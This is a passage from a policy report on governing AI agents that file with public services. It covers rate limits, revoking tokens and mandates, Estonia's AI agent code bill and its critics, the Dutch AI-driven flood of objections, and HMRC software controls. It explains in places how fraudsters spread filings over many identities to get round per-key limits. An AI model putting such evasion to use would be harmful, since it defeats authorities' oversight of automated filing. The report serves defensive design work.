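The effect of a limit depends on what the service counts. If it counts requests per key, an operator can raise its allowance by getting more keys. GSA allowed each holder of a comment-posting key to request one more without repeating the identity check, which raised the hourly maximum from 500 to 1,000. Regulations.gov had already tried a stricter rule in 2018, limiting access to one approved account per organisation after misuse degraded the system (Sunlight Foundation, *In the wake of fraudulent comments, Regulations.gov revises API policy*, 2018).

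Counting by network address has a similar weakness. The SEC's rule covers all of a user's machines, but the SEC enforces it by slowing addresses that send too many requests, and a client can spread its requests over many addresses. On its *Accessing EDGAR Data* page, the SEC also asks automated tools to include a company name and contact address in each request, but a dishonest operator can enter false ones.

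A limit on the operator covers all its keys and machines. HM Land Registry does something similar by capping a whole business unit, so a firm gains nothing by opening more staff accounts. The right limit is hard to choose. An accounting company with 8,000 clients may need to file 8,000 VAT returns in the last few days before a deadline, and a limit high enough to allow that would also allow thousands of wrong returns.

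The authority can instead count filings for each principal, whichever operator sends them. This requires a reliable identity for the principal and a single count. UPI's cap on balance checks lacks a single count. It applies to each app separately, so a customer with two apps can check 100 times a day, as BOOM's *NPCI Rolls Out New Limits On UPI Balance Checks, Among Other Guidelines* (2025) points out. Schmitz and colleagues recommend adding digital identity to the services most exposed to surges, partly because a service can then enforce a cap for each claimant automatically.

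The law already limits how many times some acts can be done. A company owes one VAT return per quarter, so the authority can refuse a second original return regardless of how many keys or operators the company uses. Corrections need a separate, low limit. Limits are much harder to set for information requests or complaints, since one person may have good reason to make several.

### Five hundred identities

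Suppose a fraudster controls 500 identities, and the authority gives each one the same allowance of b = 20 and r = 10 an hour. Seven hours pass between the first misuse and the effective cut-off. Each identity can make 90 filings in that time, for a total of 45,000.

The maximum depends on what the authority counts. If it knows that all 500 identities belong to one operator and applies the same allowance to that operator, the maximum falls to 90. If the identities are 500 taxpayers and each may file one return for the quarter, the maximum is 500. But if the fraudster has set up 500 apparently unrelated operators, and the law doesn't limit the number of filings, the maximum remains 45,000.

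The authority can also make identities harder to obtain. GSA required an organisation's address, telephone number and tax ID before it enabled a key for comments. If each false identity costs the fraudster €100, 500 of them cost €50,000, or about €1.11 per filing. This would probably deter someone who wants to flood a consultation with comments, but it would not deter someone who expects thousands of euros from each false refund claim. The authority would therefore need to check refund claims before paying them.

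### What a service can withdraw

Once the authority knows about the misuse, it can withdraw access at several levels. In the case of the bakery whose VAT return an accounting company's agent files, the effects would be as follows:

| Withdrawn | What stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Session | The agent's current connection | A new session under the same mandate |
| Mandate | The agent's work for the bakery | The agent's work for other clients |
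| Credential, such as the operator's key | Every request signed with that key | Requests signed with the operator's other keys |
| Operator's licence | All the operator's agents, for all its clients | Clients' own use of the website, or of another operator |

The right level of revocation depends on the cause of the problem. If the bakery's director no longer wants the service, cancelling the mandate is enough. If someone has stolen the accounting company's private key, the authority should cancel the key and enrol a new one. An operator that knowingly files false returns should lose its licence, because it would simply replace a cancelled key.

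Under its *Terms of use*, HMRC can remove a developer's access temporarily or permanently, and it may refuse new credentials to a developer that persistently breaks the terms. Refusing credentials prevents a banned developer from enrolling again, but only if HMRC recognises the applicant, and a fraudster can apply through a new company.

Software can also undo an incomplete revocation through its normal operation. According to HMRC's *User-restricted endpoints* page, an access token lasts four hours, after which the software can use a second credential, called a refresh token, to get another. The software can keep doing this for 18 months before the user has to give permission again. If an authority with such a system cancelled only the access token, the agent's software would treat the cancellation as an ordinary expiry and request a new token, so the authority has to cancel the refresh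 token too.

### Short-lived tokens and revocation lists

A tax authority that issues its own tokens can look up their status in its own records, but an outside service, such as a bank that accepts a state identity, has to learn of a revocation from the issuer.

A bank could check every credential with its issuer. It would learn of a revocation almost immediately, but it could not serve anyone while the issuer's system was down, and the issuer would see where people used their identities. Alternatively, the bank could download a list of revoked credentials every hour. This reveals less about individual customers and still works during a short outage, but a credential revoked just after one download remains usable until the next.

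If tokens are short-lived, the bank doesn't need a revocation list, because the issuer can cut off an agent by not renewing its token. The agent loses access when its current token expires. But shorter-lived tokens must be renewed more often. If 100,000 agents hold four-hour tokens, the issuer must renew about 25,000 an hour, whereas five-minute tokens would require 1.2 million renewals an hour. A ten-minute failure of the renewal system would lock out every agent with a five-minute token, but only a small share of those with four-hour tokens.

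Renewal is a greater burden when it requires a person. EDGAR deactivates a filer's token every year and an individual user's token every 30 days, according to *Generate API Tokens*, a help page from the software vendor insightsoftware. When the SEC proposed its rules, *Comments for File Number S7-15-23* (Danneffel, 2023) objected on behalf of a company that makes filing software. Its customers had no other reason to log in to EDGAR regularly, and Danneffel expected "more frustration and annoyance than value". The company had a commercial interest in easier rules, but the problem is real for anyone who files only occasionally. An authority can reduce it by letting software renew the access token automatically and asking the person to renew only the underlying mandate.

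### Detection and propagation

The delay between misuse and cut-off has two parts. Detection is the time the authority takes to notice the misuse and decide to act. Propagation is the time from that decision until every service stops accepting the agent's credentials. In the example with 500 identities, each hour of delay in either part allows another 500 × 10 = 5,000 filings.

Suppose the seven hours consist of three for detection and four for propagation, because the services accept four-hour tokens without checking their status. The table compares this with a slower detection and with an immediate cut-off:

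| Detection | Propagation | Filings per identity | Filings by 500 identities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 4 hours | 90 | 45,000 |
| 3 hours | None | 50 | 25,000 |
| 3 days | 4 hours | 780 | 390,000 |
| 3 days | None | 740 | 370,000 |

Making the cut-off immediate prevents 44% of the filings when detection takes three hours, but only 5% when it takes three days. The burst allowance also lets the 500 identities make at least 10,000 filings before anyone has had time to react.

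When filings look plausible, detecting misuse will usually take longer than propagating the revocation. Engineers can limit propagation time by choosing a token lifetime or a download interval, but nothing similar limits how long a false return can go unnoticed. The bakery's missing €2,000 might go undiscovered until an audit a year later. Propagation time matters more for crude misuse that a program can spot within minutes, such as 500 companies asking for refunds to the same bank account.

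Even an obvious problem can take a long time to stop. UPI's outages were visible at once, but more than four months passed between the first outage and the new caps. An authority can act faster if it decides in advance which signs justify a temporary suspension and who may order it. Receipts help with less obvious problems, because a director who receives one for a return she did not approve can report it the same day.

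### When one operator serves thousands of people

Suppose criminals have taken over 40 accounts at the accounting company with 8,000 clients. If the authority suspends the company, it also blocks the other 7,960 clients, perhaps just before their returns are due. Cancelling only the 40 mandates does much less damage, provided the authority can tell which accounts the criminals control. If the fault lies in the agent's software and could affect any client, the authority may have to suspend the whole operator. Governments have made similar decisions about identity systems. Estonia suspended the certificates of vulnerable identity cards in 2017, and India has suspended companies' licences to verify people.

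A single credential can also give access to many people's data. Under HMRC's sign-in rules, a business can access only its own data, but an accountant can access the data of all their clients. A hijacked agent that works through an accountant's login may therefore expose the data of hundreds of businesses. Separate mandates for each client would let the authority stop the agent's work for a single client and would limit what someone could do with a stolen token.

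NDTV's *Big changes for UPI users* (2025) reports that NPCI warned payment firms in a circular that they may face fines, restrictions on their use of the interface, or a stop on new customers. A stop on new customers hurts the firm's growth but lets its current users keep paying. This penalty suits an operator that is slow to fix a fault, but it doesn't stop criminals from using accounts they already control. To protect those accounts, the authority could require the client to confirm every return from that operator until the operator has repaired its system.

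The US government's closure of its comment-posting interface affected a whole group of operators. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *GSA Disabled Advocacy Group Comment Tool* (2025), advocacy groups could no longer collect comments on their own sites and submit them, though anyone could still comment on Regulations.gov. Skerry argues in *No Comment* that the closure gave corporations and their lobbyists the upper hand. She writes for Public Citizen, which had used the interface and so lost access itself. Still, people who rely on an intermediary because they do not know the official website lose more from such a closure than experienced lobbyists do.

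An operator's size may also protect it from punishment. If one company files a third of a country's VAT returns, suspending it could disrupt tax collection, and the company knows this. The authority's threat of suspension is more credible if clients can move their records to another operator quickly, or if the public website can handle the extra users.

### Limits on the act itself

A rate limit slows all the requests it covers, harmless or serious. An action limit puts a cap, delay or confirmation step on a consequential action, whoever performs it. These are the service's own limits in Loosemore's scheme. Their various forms fail in different circumstances.

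A spending cap limits the loss from one act or one account. India's UPI Circle feature lets an account holder give another person or device permission to pay, but only within rules the holder has set. Khaitan & Co's *Enabling Agentic Payments on UPI Rails* (2025) describes how a later circular builds on this to let AI agents make payments. Such a cap protects an account holder whose agent goes wrong. It is weaker against someone who controls many accounts, since 500 identities with a cap of €10,000 each can together claim €5 million.

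Fresh confirmation requires the principal to approve a specific act. It works well when a criminal controls the agent but does not have the director's phone. It does not help against a fraudster who created the identities himself, because he can approve every request.

A waiting period can help in both cases. If the authority holds each refund for eight hours, and detects and blocks the fraudulent identities within seven, it can cancel all 45,000 claims before any money leaves. This works only if someone uses the time to check the claims, for example by notifying the taxpayer and comparing the claim with earlier returns. An eight-hour delay achieves little for plausible claims that take weeks to investigate, and a longer one hurts businesses that need the money. The authority could reserve long delays for unusual acts, such as a large refund to a bank account added the previous day.

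Regulations.gov held comments in a similar way. An agency had to approve each one before it appeared on the site, so a program could submit 500 an hour but could not publish any of them immediately. But a hold alone does not reduce the work of the agency staff who have to deal with the queue.

Reversal corrects an act that has already taken effect. SEC staff can authorise the removal of a filing that someone submitted for the wrong company. But if they remove it on a later day, the earlier daily index still lists it, and investors may already have read it. A registrar can restore a director whom an agent removed by mistake, but cannot easily recover a loan that a bank made to the false director. Reversal is therefore most useful for acts whose effects stay inside the state's system for some time, and a waiting period can keep them there.

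### A lawful flood

The methods above are meant for filings that are wrong or unauthorised. But AI also helps people file legitimate requests, and enough of these can overwhelm a service.

In the Dutch municipality of Montferland, objections to property-tax valuations rose by 400% in late 2022 and early 2023, after an entrepreneur developed an AI model for filing them in bulk. NL Times' *AI-generated objections overwhelm Dutch municipalities* (2024) attributes the figure to the municipality's AI specialist. Owners filled in a short online form and paid the firms nothing. Each objection could cost a municipality around €600. Some later objections contained AI errors, including a complaint about noise from a mill that had been gone for 50 years.

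Many of the objections were justified, however. The national supervisor of these valuations publishes figures for homes in Waarderingskamer's *Staat van de WOZ 2026* (2026):

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homes under objection | 685,000 | 355,000 | 286,000 | 220,000 |
| Of these, through no-cure-no-pay firms | 305,000 | 188,000 | 154,000 | 36,000 |
| Share of objections upheld | 33.7% | 33.8% | 30.2% | Not yet known |
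| Average rise in home valuations | 17.0% | 2.8% | 5.4% | 10.6% |

In 2023 about a third of the objections succeeded. A limit of one objection per home would have stopped almost no objections, because most owners needed only one. A strict cap on each firm would have reduced the number, but it would have turned owners away based on their place in the queue, including those whose homes the municipality had overvalued. Revoking the firms' access would also have turned those owners away, even though helping an owner object is legal.

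The Dutch government changed the firms' incentives instead. A law that took effect in 2024 curbed their earnings from the legal costs that municipalities reimburse. Waarderingskamer thinks objections fell in 2026 largely because these firms were less active. The law cannot explain the whole decline since 2023, because valuations had risen unusually sharply that year and objections made without such firms fell too. But in 2026, objections through the firms fell by more than three-quarters even though valuations rose by 10.6%, which is hard to explain without the change in incentives. Waarderingskamer also believes owners can still object easily, although the figures do not show how many owners with a good case no longer try.

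Rate limits are even less useful when requests become longer. Schmitz and colleagues found that requests became more complex in 90% of their 84 cases and more numerous in 60%, with half showing both. Some letters to German social courts ran to more than 4,000 pages, and a claimant who sends one such letter a year is well within any rate limit. A length limit addresses this more directly. GSA's comment form has a limit of 5,000 characters, though it also accepts attachments. Structured forms restrict requests further, but they can leave no room for a fact that matters to an unusual case.

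A large number of people can also cause the problem. When a go-kart track risked losing its lease, its supporters used AI to help send the local council 3,682 submissions. RadicalxChange's *Building the canals before the flood* repeats the operator's boast that the 345,000 words would take staff 45 days to read. The submissions averaged only 94 words each. Neither a per-person cap nor a length limit would have helped much, and the council could not dismiss the submissions as fraud just because AI had helped write them.

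The cost of making a request may fall much further. In Computer Weekly's *Flood warning*, Loosemore describes asking an agent whether his home was in the right council tax band. The agent found that his band was higher than his neighbours'. He stopped it there, but estimates that it could have researched and submitted an appeal for about 12p. He warns that governments that respond with more obstacles will start an arms race with their own citizens, and recommends clearer rules instead. Clearer rules would reduce disputes about who qualifies, but a service that has relied on people giving up will still need more money or a narrower entitlement.

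A service that cannot handle every request has to prioritise. mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) gives two British examples. The information regulator considers public benefit when deciding which complaints about information requests to handle first. The British Academy draws lots among research grant applications that score above a threshold, so that applicants gain nothing by polishing them further. A lottery would be a poor way to decide who receives a benefit that the law guarantees, though it may be fair for grants.

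Services can also remove the reason for a request. mySociety, a British civic technology charity, publishes the answers to information requests made through its website, so the next person may not need to ask. Dutch municipalities will have to check a home's details with its owner periodically before setting its value, and many already correct simple errors without a formal objection. An owner whose valuation is right from the start has no reason to send an agent to challenge it.

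## What are governments building for AI agents now?

On 12 November 2026, Estonia's cabinet approved a bill that would let a person register a separate code for an AI agent that acts in their name. A tax board could then tell the agent from its owner, and perhaps block the agent without locking the owner out. CPO Magazine's *Estonia Plans Digital IDs for AI Agents for Accountability Purposes* calls the plan the first concrete government proposal of its kind. A company that helped design Estonia's digital state thinks the plan could be dangerous, and its main objection would apply to any country that started with a register.

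### A number that anyone may know

Every Estonian resident has an eleven-digit personal code, the isikukood. Government registers, banks, pharmacies and schools all file their records under this code, so their systems can exchange data and reliably match each person's records.

Like a company number, Estonia's personal identification code is only an identifier, and it appears openly on invoices and class lists. To act as its owner, someone also needs an ID card or Smart-ID and its PINs. Ilves (2026), in *Built for Delegation*, calls the number "an address, not a lock". Estonians log in with their credentials nearly 500 million times a year, about once a day per resident, and give more than 100 million digital signatures.

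Luukas Ilves has a professional connection to the plan he describes. Veriff, an identity-verification company, introduces him as AI adviser to Estonia's Government Office and adviser to Ukraine's digital ministry. He says his article offers personal reflections, not government policy.

In most other countries, according to Ilves, digital identity mainly means a credential that reveals as little as possible about its holder. But a tax board has to record who may act for whom, and an Estonian mandate does this by linking one identifier to another. If the bakery from the earlier example were Estonian and authorised an accountant to file its VAT returns, the mandate would contain the bakery's registry code and the accountant's personal code. An agent has no number that the bakery could enter as the recipient, and the agent code is meant to provide one.

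### What an accountant has that an agent lacks

Estonians already delegate a great deal online. An accountant files a company's taxes under her own identity, using rights the company has given her, so she never needs the owner's login. The tax board's menu offers at least 191 permissions for tax and customs reporting alone. A parent can see a child's prescriptions in the health portal. A company can let an employee prepare bank payments that only a board member can approve.

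When the accountant files a return, the tax board knows that she is not the owner, what the owner has allowed her to do, and when her authority ends. The board knows none of this when an agent files it through the owner's login. Ilves argues that the accountant and the agent no longer differ in the work they can do, since software can already reconcile the accounts and draft the return. However, only the accountant has a recognised position in the system of mandates.

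| Who files the bakery's return | Identity at login | What the tax board can tell | How the bakery can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The director | Her own | The director's account is open | Not needed |
| An accountant | The accountant's own | An accountant is acting, with these rights, until this date | Withdraw the mandate |
| An agent with the director's login | The director's | The director's account is open | End the session |
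| An agent with its own code and mandate | The agent code | Software linked to the director is acting, with these rights, until this date | Withdraw the mandate or the code |

The last row holds only if the tax board accepts mandates for agent codes and the agent can prove the code is its own, and having a register doesn't guarantee either.

Estonia's shared mandate system, Pääsuke, lets connected services check who may represent whom. According to a legal opinion from the Estonian Information System Authority (RIA, 2026), only public bodies and private bodies that perform public tasks can supply mandate data, but any connected company can accept it. If Pääsuke accepted agent codes, connected companies could also recognise an agent's authority, and the code would be useful well beyond the tax board.

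The comparison with an accountant works well for the records a service keeps but is less convincing on responsibility. An accountant can question a strange instruction, and a client can sue her for a bad mistake. Her personal code identifies her, whereas an agent code identifies the client. If the bakery's agent claims the director's private spending as business purchases, the code shows that the director's software did it but not which company made or ran it, so the director would have to pursue the operator herself.

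### From June to November

The Eesti.ai advisory board, set up by Prime Minister Kristen Michal, agreed in June to create "AI ID codes". The Government of Estonia's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026) describes a system that would let people, companies and other organisations give an agent limited powers without handing over access to all their rights, services and data. The announcement did not give a start date or specify who would be liable for an agent's mistakes.

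Ilves denies that Estonia aims to give agents rights or legal personhood. He cites two accounts that suggested more, a Bloomberg headline about granting legal rights to bots and a former Estonian minister's claim that the country was about to create the first official non-human member of society. In the design Ilves describes, a person asks for a "linked machine identity". Its number has the same format as a personal code but comes from a visibly different series, probably beginning with 9, and the state keeps it in a separate register.

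This design gives each person one extra identity number, which they can lend to whatever software they are using at the time, instead of giving each agent its own. Ilves credits the reasoning to Taavi Kotka, the government's former chief information officer, who considers this more practical because a person may run dozens of agents in dozens of versions in a single day, and nobody could register them all.

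In *Before we power businesses with AI agents*, Liina Vahtras (2026), the Minister of Economic Affairs and Industry, called in September for closing an accountability gap before businesses come to rely on agents. But the draft law of October postpones registration for businesses. According to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), summarising a report by the public broadcaster ERR, the original plan let individuals and companies register several agents each. Under the narrower version, only individuals can register, with one agent per person, and the government will see how this works before going further.

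Estonia's cabinet approved the bill on 12 November. Teige (2026) reports in *Estonia's Code for AI* that it amends the Public Information Act, which also governs the state's databases. The bill still needs a vote in the Riigikogu, Estonia's parliament, before anyone can register a code.

### What one code per person can do

Suppose the bakery's director uses one agent for her taxes, another for her medical appointments and a third for shopping. If all three share her agent code, a service can detect that software is acting for her but not which agent it is. If the shopping agent starts to misbehave, cancelling the code stops the other two as well. She could avoid this by withdrawing only the mandates that the shopping agent uses, as long as the other two don't need them.

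Sharing a code causes a larger problem for the authorities. If one operator's software were faulty, the tax board would want to suspend only that operator's agents. But a code linked only to a person does not show which operator's software that person uses. Estonia would have to record the operator somewhere else, such as in the credential the agent uses to log in.

The narrower draft also leaves out much of the work for which the accountant was the model. VAT returns, payroll declarations and annual accounts are mostly company matters. The director could register a code for herself, but the tax board would have to write rules on whether the bakery could then give that code a mandate. People will start with their private affairs, where most tasks are simpler and mistakes usually do less harm. This is a sensible way to find faults, but the government will learn little from a trial with individuals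 about the accounting firm whose agent acts for 8,000 clients.

It is also unclear what a person would register. Daily Baltic describes one *agent* per individual, whereas Ilves describes one *identity* that any number of agents can use. Vahtras seems closer to Ilves. She says the codes would not give agents identities of their own and would only help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name. The limit of one is harmless if the code stands for all of a person's software, but if it stands for a single agent, people who use several will have to leave the rest unregistered.

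### The case against the register

Cybernetica, the IT company that helped design Estonia's e-government, sent 11 pages of comments on the October draft. It called the draft incomplete, contradictory and badly prepared, warned that adopting it as written could be dangerous, and advised ministries not to approve it.

Arne Ansper, a development manager at Cybernetica, raised the central objection, telling ERR that registration does not make an agent secure. He said the agent also needs strong authentication and a way to sign, at about the level of an ID card, Mobile-ID or Smart-ID. Otherwise, he warned, an agent with weak security and broad authority could lower the security of the whole system.

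The bakery's director protects her tax account with Smart-ID, so a thief needs her phone and her PIN to get in. She then registers an agent, gives it every tax permission because she is unsure which ones it needs, and lets it log in with a password saved in a file on her laptop. A thief who gets that file can now bypass Smart-ID and use all of those permissions.

An agent with no code has a different weakness. In Amorelli's experiment, the user confirmed each session with Smart-ID, but the agent could then use the whole account. A weak login might well be safer than that if it only let the agent view one declaration, but it would be worse if it let the agent file everything. The credential therefore has to match the mandate, and someone other than a busy director should probably decide which kind of login each permission requires.

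It is hard to give an agent a credential as secure as an ID card. The card is safe partly because a thief would also need the PIN. An agent that works unattended must hold everything it needs to log in, so an intruder who takes over its computer may get all of it. Engineers can prevent the agent's key from being copied by keeping it in a chip that never releases it, and they can require the owner to approve serious actions by phone. But an intruder who controls the agent can still use the key for anything that doesn't need approval.

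An entry in the register would show that a certain person had registered a certain code, but not that a given request came from that person's software or that the owner had authorised it. According to Teige, the harder question is who authorised the action.

The cabinet's description of the code's purpose invites this criticism. According to *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026), a report in the Russian-language Estonian business newspaper Деловые ведомости, the code should make clear whether a person or an agent performed an act, and guarantee that agents' actions are safe, controllable and linked to a specific person. The code can help link actions to a person, and can help distinguish software from people when the software uses it. Control requires mandates and services that enforce them. The code can't guarantee safety either, because an agent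 with a valid code can still file an incorrect return.

### Twelve days to comment

The way the government prepared the bill also drew criticism. The government allowed 12 days for comments. Деловые ведомости's *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* (2026) reported in October that practitioners, state agencies and lawyers had criticised the draft, while the other ministries kept silent.

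No ministry had approved the draft by the deadline, and the only government body that had was the State Chancellery. The Chancellery, also called the Government Office in English, backs the Eesti.ai programme and has Ilves as an adviser, so its approval is weak evidence that the plan had convinced anyone new. The ministries' silence may mean that they agreed with Cybernetica, or only that they needed more than 12 days. The cabinet approved the bill less than three weeks after Daily Baltic reported the objections. According to Деловые ведомости, supporters called it a bold step and critics called it a PR trick.

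A short consultation is a poor way to design a security system, because the system's faults tend to lie in details that only specialists notice. Moving quickly has some merit, since people are already using agents with their own logins and every month of delay makes this more common, but a few more weeks of consultation would have done little harm.

### How the plan's defenders answer

Vahtras defends the bill by pointing out that people already let agents read their email, compare phone plans and check bank balances. An agent that books a flight may need the user's credit card details, which creates a security risk. She sees such cases as evidence that the state should regulate agents.

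The flight is an odd example, because even with an agent code, the user would still have to give the agent their card details. The code could help only if airlines and card companies read it and changed how they take payments. Vahtras's more modest claim, that the codes help people distinguish themselves from their software, is easier to defend. A director who disputes a tax return would benefit from a record showing that an agent submitted it.

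Ilves published his article in August, two months before Cybernetica's comments, but it partly answers them. In his design, the code is one of several layers. Mandates attach to the code, and software can "authenticate as and act through" it, which assumes that somebody will issue a credential. He and Ansper agree that the code alone neither helps a thief who knows it nor protects its owner.

Ilves and Cybernetica differ over how much Estonia already has. Ilves stresses how little is new, because the country would be extending tools that have worked for years. Cybernetica's comments focus on what those tools do not yet provide, which is a credential for an AI agent that cannot physically hold a card or keep a PIN secret from itself.

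Creating the number first gives registers and services time to make room for a new kind of recipient, and it settles the format of the codes so that companies can write software for them. But once the codes exist, people will want to use them, and services will be under pressure to accept whatever login is available. The bill's order of work seems acceptable if, until agents have a strong credential, services accept the code only as a label on actions that owners have confirmed with their own credential. This would improve the records without opening a new way into anyone's account.

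### Reason Reserve and the receiving service

A mandate can limit an agent only if some system enforces it. Enforcement is most reliable in the system that receives the action, as when the card company declined the $24 million book order.

In its Reason Reserve project, the Estonian Information System Authority is working on how a public service verifies an agent's authority, permits the right actions and keeps a record. The agent code belongs to a separate AI identity initiative, which deals with how a person or business grants that authority. The two inform each other but have different timetables.

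The project has four areas of work. It will define how a service can establish whom an agent represents and what it may do. It will also define what a service needs to know about an agent, and the people or organisations responsible for it, to trust it, and how they can share this information. The third area is assessing existing technical standards and writing common requirements for cooperation between agents and services. Finally, the project will test one complete service process, including the permission checks, the evidence of what the agent did, and the points at which a human has to step in. The Authority gives a permit application as an example but has not said which process it will choose.

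Several of the project's principles are stricter than they look. The Authority wants permissions to be revocable, "with further actions under those permissions prevented". Deleting a mandate from a register would not achieve this if services still accepted saved copies. Another principle requires a way to establish what an agent did and under which authority. One code per person would identify the owner and perhaps the mandate, but not which of that person's agents made a mistake. Reason Reserve's work on trust may therefore require information about operators, which the agent code lacks.

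The project has a budget of €1 million over two years, ending in April 2028, or about €42,000 a month. That is enough for analysis, guidance and one good test, but hardly enough to rebuild the services. In late October the Authority had not set a date for consulting the market. If parliament passes the bill quickly, Estonians could hold agent codes long before most public services have agreed on how to check them.

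Reason Reserve also has an advantage over the register because its results would be useful even if Estonia dropped the code. A service has to separate viewing, acting and signing whichever number an agent presents. The Authority plans to check whether existing systems, such as Pääsuke, already meet part of the need, though it would have been better to settle this before the law was drafted.

### Can agents reach public services at all?

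In most countries, an agent has trouble even finding the right page. *RADAR* (Jordan, Peixoto and Ramos-Maqueda, 2026), a study by World Bank researchers, tested this in 166 countries. Ilves was among the contributors.

The study had two parts. In the first, four AI models answered questions about 20 public services, such as how to renew an ID card or where to file taxes. Two models graded the answers, mainly on whether they were specific and based on official sources. In the second part, agents tried to reach one service, usually the page for obtaining a birth certificate. Some agents read the web pages' code, and others used screenshots, which show the pages as a person would see them. Both parts were scored from 0 to 10.

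In every country, the answers scored higher than the agents' attempts to reach the service, and the gap was no smaller in rich countries. The size of the gap means little because the two scores measure different things by different rules. The test was also narrow, with one task per country, and newer models have since overtaken those used for the final data collection in March 2026. Still, the same pattern is unlikely to appear in 166 countries by accident.

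The causes differ too. The quality of the answers correlated with how much text exists online in a country's main language, while agents' success correlated with the state of the country's web presence, which a government can change more quickly. Jordan and colleagues recommend stable web addresses, links that lead directly to a service, and pages that do not depend heavily on code running in the visitor's browser. They also advise governments to adjust their rules on automated visitors to let legitimate ones through.

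That last recommendation raises the question of who is legitimate. Jordan and colleagues acknowledge that some barriers may be proper security or authorisation controls, but they deliberately don't account for this in the score. A low score can therefore result from a broken link or from a check that is working as intended. A person whose agent fails can't tell which was the cause either, because she learns only that the task was not completed.

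A government loses almost nothing by letting agents read public information. It can publish clear guidance and open data in machine-readable form without changing its transactions. This helps people find out what they are entitled to, but gives the government no control over what their agents do next. Making a login page easier for agents to use is riskier. Unless the service also gives agents a separate way to identify themselves, they will log in as their owners, and more will do so as the page becomes easier for them to use.

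### Agents that the state runs itself

Some governments prefer to supply the agent themselves. Ukraine has Diia.AI, a platform on which agents deliver public services. Jordan and colleagues describe it as an early national step and quote Mykhailo Fedorov, then the minister in charge, who wanted people to be able to get what they need with one request or voice message. The United Arab Emirates has a more ambitious plan, announced in April, to deliver half of its government services through agents within two years, according to Project Syndicate's *Watch out for AI government*. The AI is to be an "executive partner" that makes and carries out decisions without human intervention. Reason Reserve, by contrast, calls for every process to define when a person must be involved and how they can correct an error.

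A government that runs its own agent avoids most of the difficulties in the Estonian plan. It already knows who operates the agent, and it can build the permissions into the software, watch every step and switch the agent off. No company has to enrol, and citizens do not have to work out which of 191 permissions to grant.

But a citizen may want an agent that represents her interests. A tax authority's assistant will help her file correctly, but it may be less likely to look for every deduction or suggest that she appeal the authority's decision. A state agent that also makes the decision has an even clearer conflict of interest. People who can afford an independent agent will probably use one, so the government will still have to decide how to treat agents it does not run.

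CPO Magazine reports that Argentina is drafting a law on "non-human corporations" that would not give each agent an ID. Estonia's bill ties every code to a person, whereas a non-human corporation could give software its own legal form. A harmed customer might then have only a company to sue, and that company might have no money to pay damages.

### Wallets that work across borders

Estonia's agent code is a number in an Estonian register. If the bakery started selling in Finland and its agent had to file a return there, the Finnish tax authority would not know what the code meant. It could connect to Estonia's register, but this would become laborious with 27 member states, each with its own scheme.

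The European Union may offer a better route. It is completing digital identity wallets that will let people prove facts about themselves in any member state, and has proposed a similar Business Wallet for companies. In principle, the bakery's wallet could issue its agent a signed permission to file VAT returns, which the Finnish authority could check like any other verifiable credential. This would also suit companies, which Estonia's bill initially excludes.

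So far this is a proposal by outsiders. In February, *Trusted Identities for AI Agents* (2026), an informal paper from WE BUILD, a European project that tests wallets for businesses, called for an EU strategy for safe agents based on the two wallets. It also recommends that standards bodies set up working groups on making the systems compatible. It mentions work already under way on how consumers can give agents rights, and on chains of proof that show who is accountable when something fails. In April, *AI agents cannot be governed without their own digital identity* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, went further and called for the EU to start building a dedicated identity infrastructure for agents. It points out that digital identity has always assumed that only people and legally constituted organisations take part.

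The two proposals could lead to different systems. A wallet that issues permissions keeps the person or company at the centre, and the agent only carries proof of what it may do. A dedicated identity would stay with the agent, which might make it easier to follow one agent across several owners or to find every copy of a faulty one. It would also bring back Kotka's problem, since someone would have to decide when an updated agent counts as a new one.

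The European Commission has not committed to either. When Estonia announced its codes in June, journalists asked the Commission whether it planned to extend the wallets to agents, and it did not immediately respond, according to Euractiv's *Estonia to give digital identities to AI agents* (2026). Michal hopes that Estonia can shape one of the standards of the next digital age, which it could do by showing that mandates for agents work in practice. But if the EU later chooses a different format, Estonia will have to convert its codes, and every service that has adopted them will have to support both formats.

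## What have tax authorities and company registries learned from controlling software access?

Governments have little experience with AI agents, but tax authorities have decided for decades which firms and programs may file returns. Americans filed 4.2 million tax returns electronically in 1990 and 135.5 million in 2018, according to *Taxpayer Information*, a 2019 report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO). Tax authorities in the UK, the US and Australia make firms apply for access and can withdraw it, and the UK's company registry recently began to check who is behind its filings. These bodies publish a lot about their rules but much less about the results.

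### Getting software into the UK tax system

Making Tax Digital, a British programme to move tax records online, requires nearly all VAT-registered businesses to keep digital records and file through compatible software. HMRC began extending it to income tax for businesses and landlords in April 2026. About 90% of returns came through third-party software in 2024–25, according to HMRC's plan for stricter software standards (HMRC, 2026). In a companion paper on its interfaces, HMRC (2026) counted almost 3,000 software providers, up from about 600 ten years earlier, and 5.4 billion requests in a year.

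A developer first builds and tests the software in a separate environment, following the steps in HMRC's *Getting started*, and then applies for live access. HMRC asks for a named person responsible for the software, proof that the organisation is officially registered, and answers to a list of questions, which HMRC staff review. Most of the questions concern security and data protection, such as whether the developer encrypts customers' data, limits staff access to it and has tested the software against intruders.

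This review is a much weaker check on whether the software calculates tax correctly. HMRC wants its new standards to put more weight on accuracy, and is considering testing products against current legislation before they go live. But it expects to be evaluating and refining the standards until late 2027, and AI agents will probably be filing many returns by then.

Once the software is live, each taxpayer has to authorise it. The taxpayer signs in on HMRC's own page and gives consent, and the software receives a token, much as in the bakery example. HMRC (2026) forbids the software from collecting the taxpayer's login details. According to HMRC's *Development practices*, a developer needs only one live application for all its customers because the tokens distinguish between them. HMRC could therefore stop the software for one customer without removing the application.

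### Fraud data with no person at the device

Software that files VAT or income tax returns through Making Tax Digital must by law send HMRC information about the user's device with each request, according to HMRC's *Send fraud prevention data* (2025). HMRC uses the data to protect accounts and support prosecutions. Taxpayers cannot opt out, because under HMRC's *Transaction monitoring privacy notice* the monitoring does not depend on their consent.

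The data can help HMRC notice when someone other than the account holder is filing. Suppose the bakery were British and its director always filed from the same laptop. HMRC would see the same device number, time zone and screen size every quarter. A return from an unfamiliar device in another time zone would stand out, even if the thief who sent it had a valid token.

The required items depend on how the software connects. HMRC's *Directions under regulation 2(2) of the Delivery of Tax Information through Software*, which have the force of law, list 14 items for a desktop program that connects directly to HMRC, and 11 for an automatic process that no user initiates:

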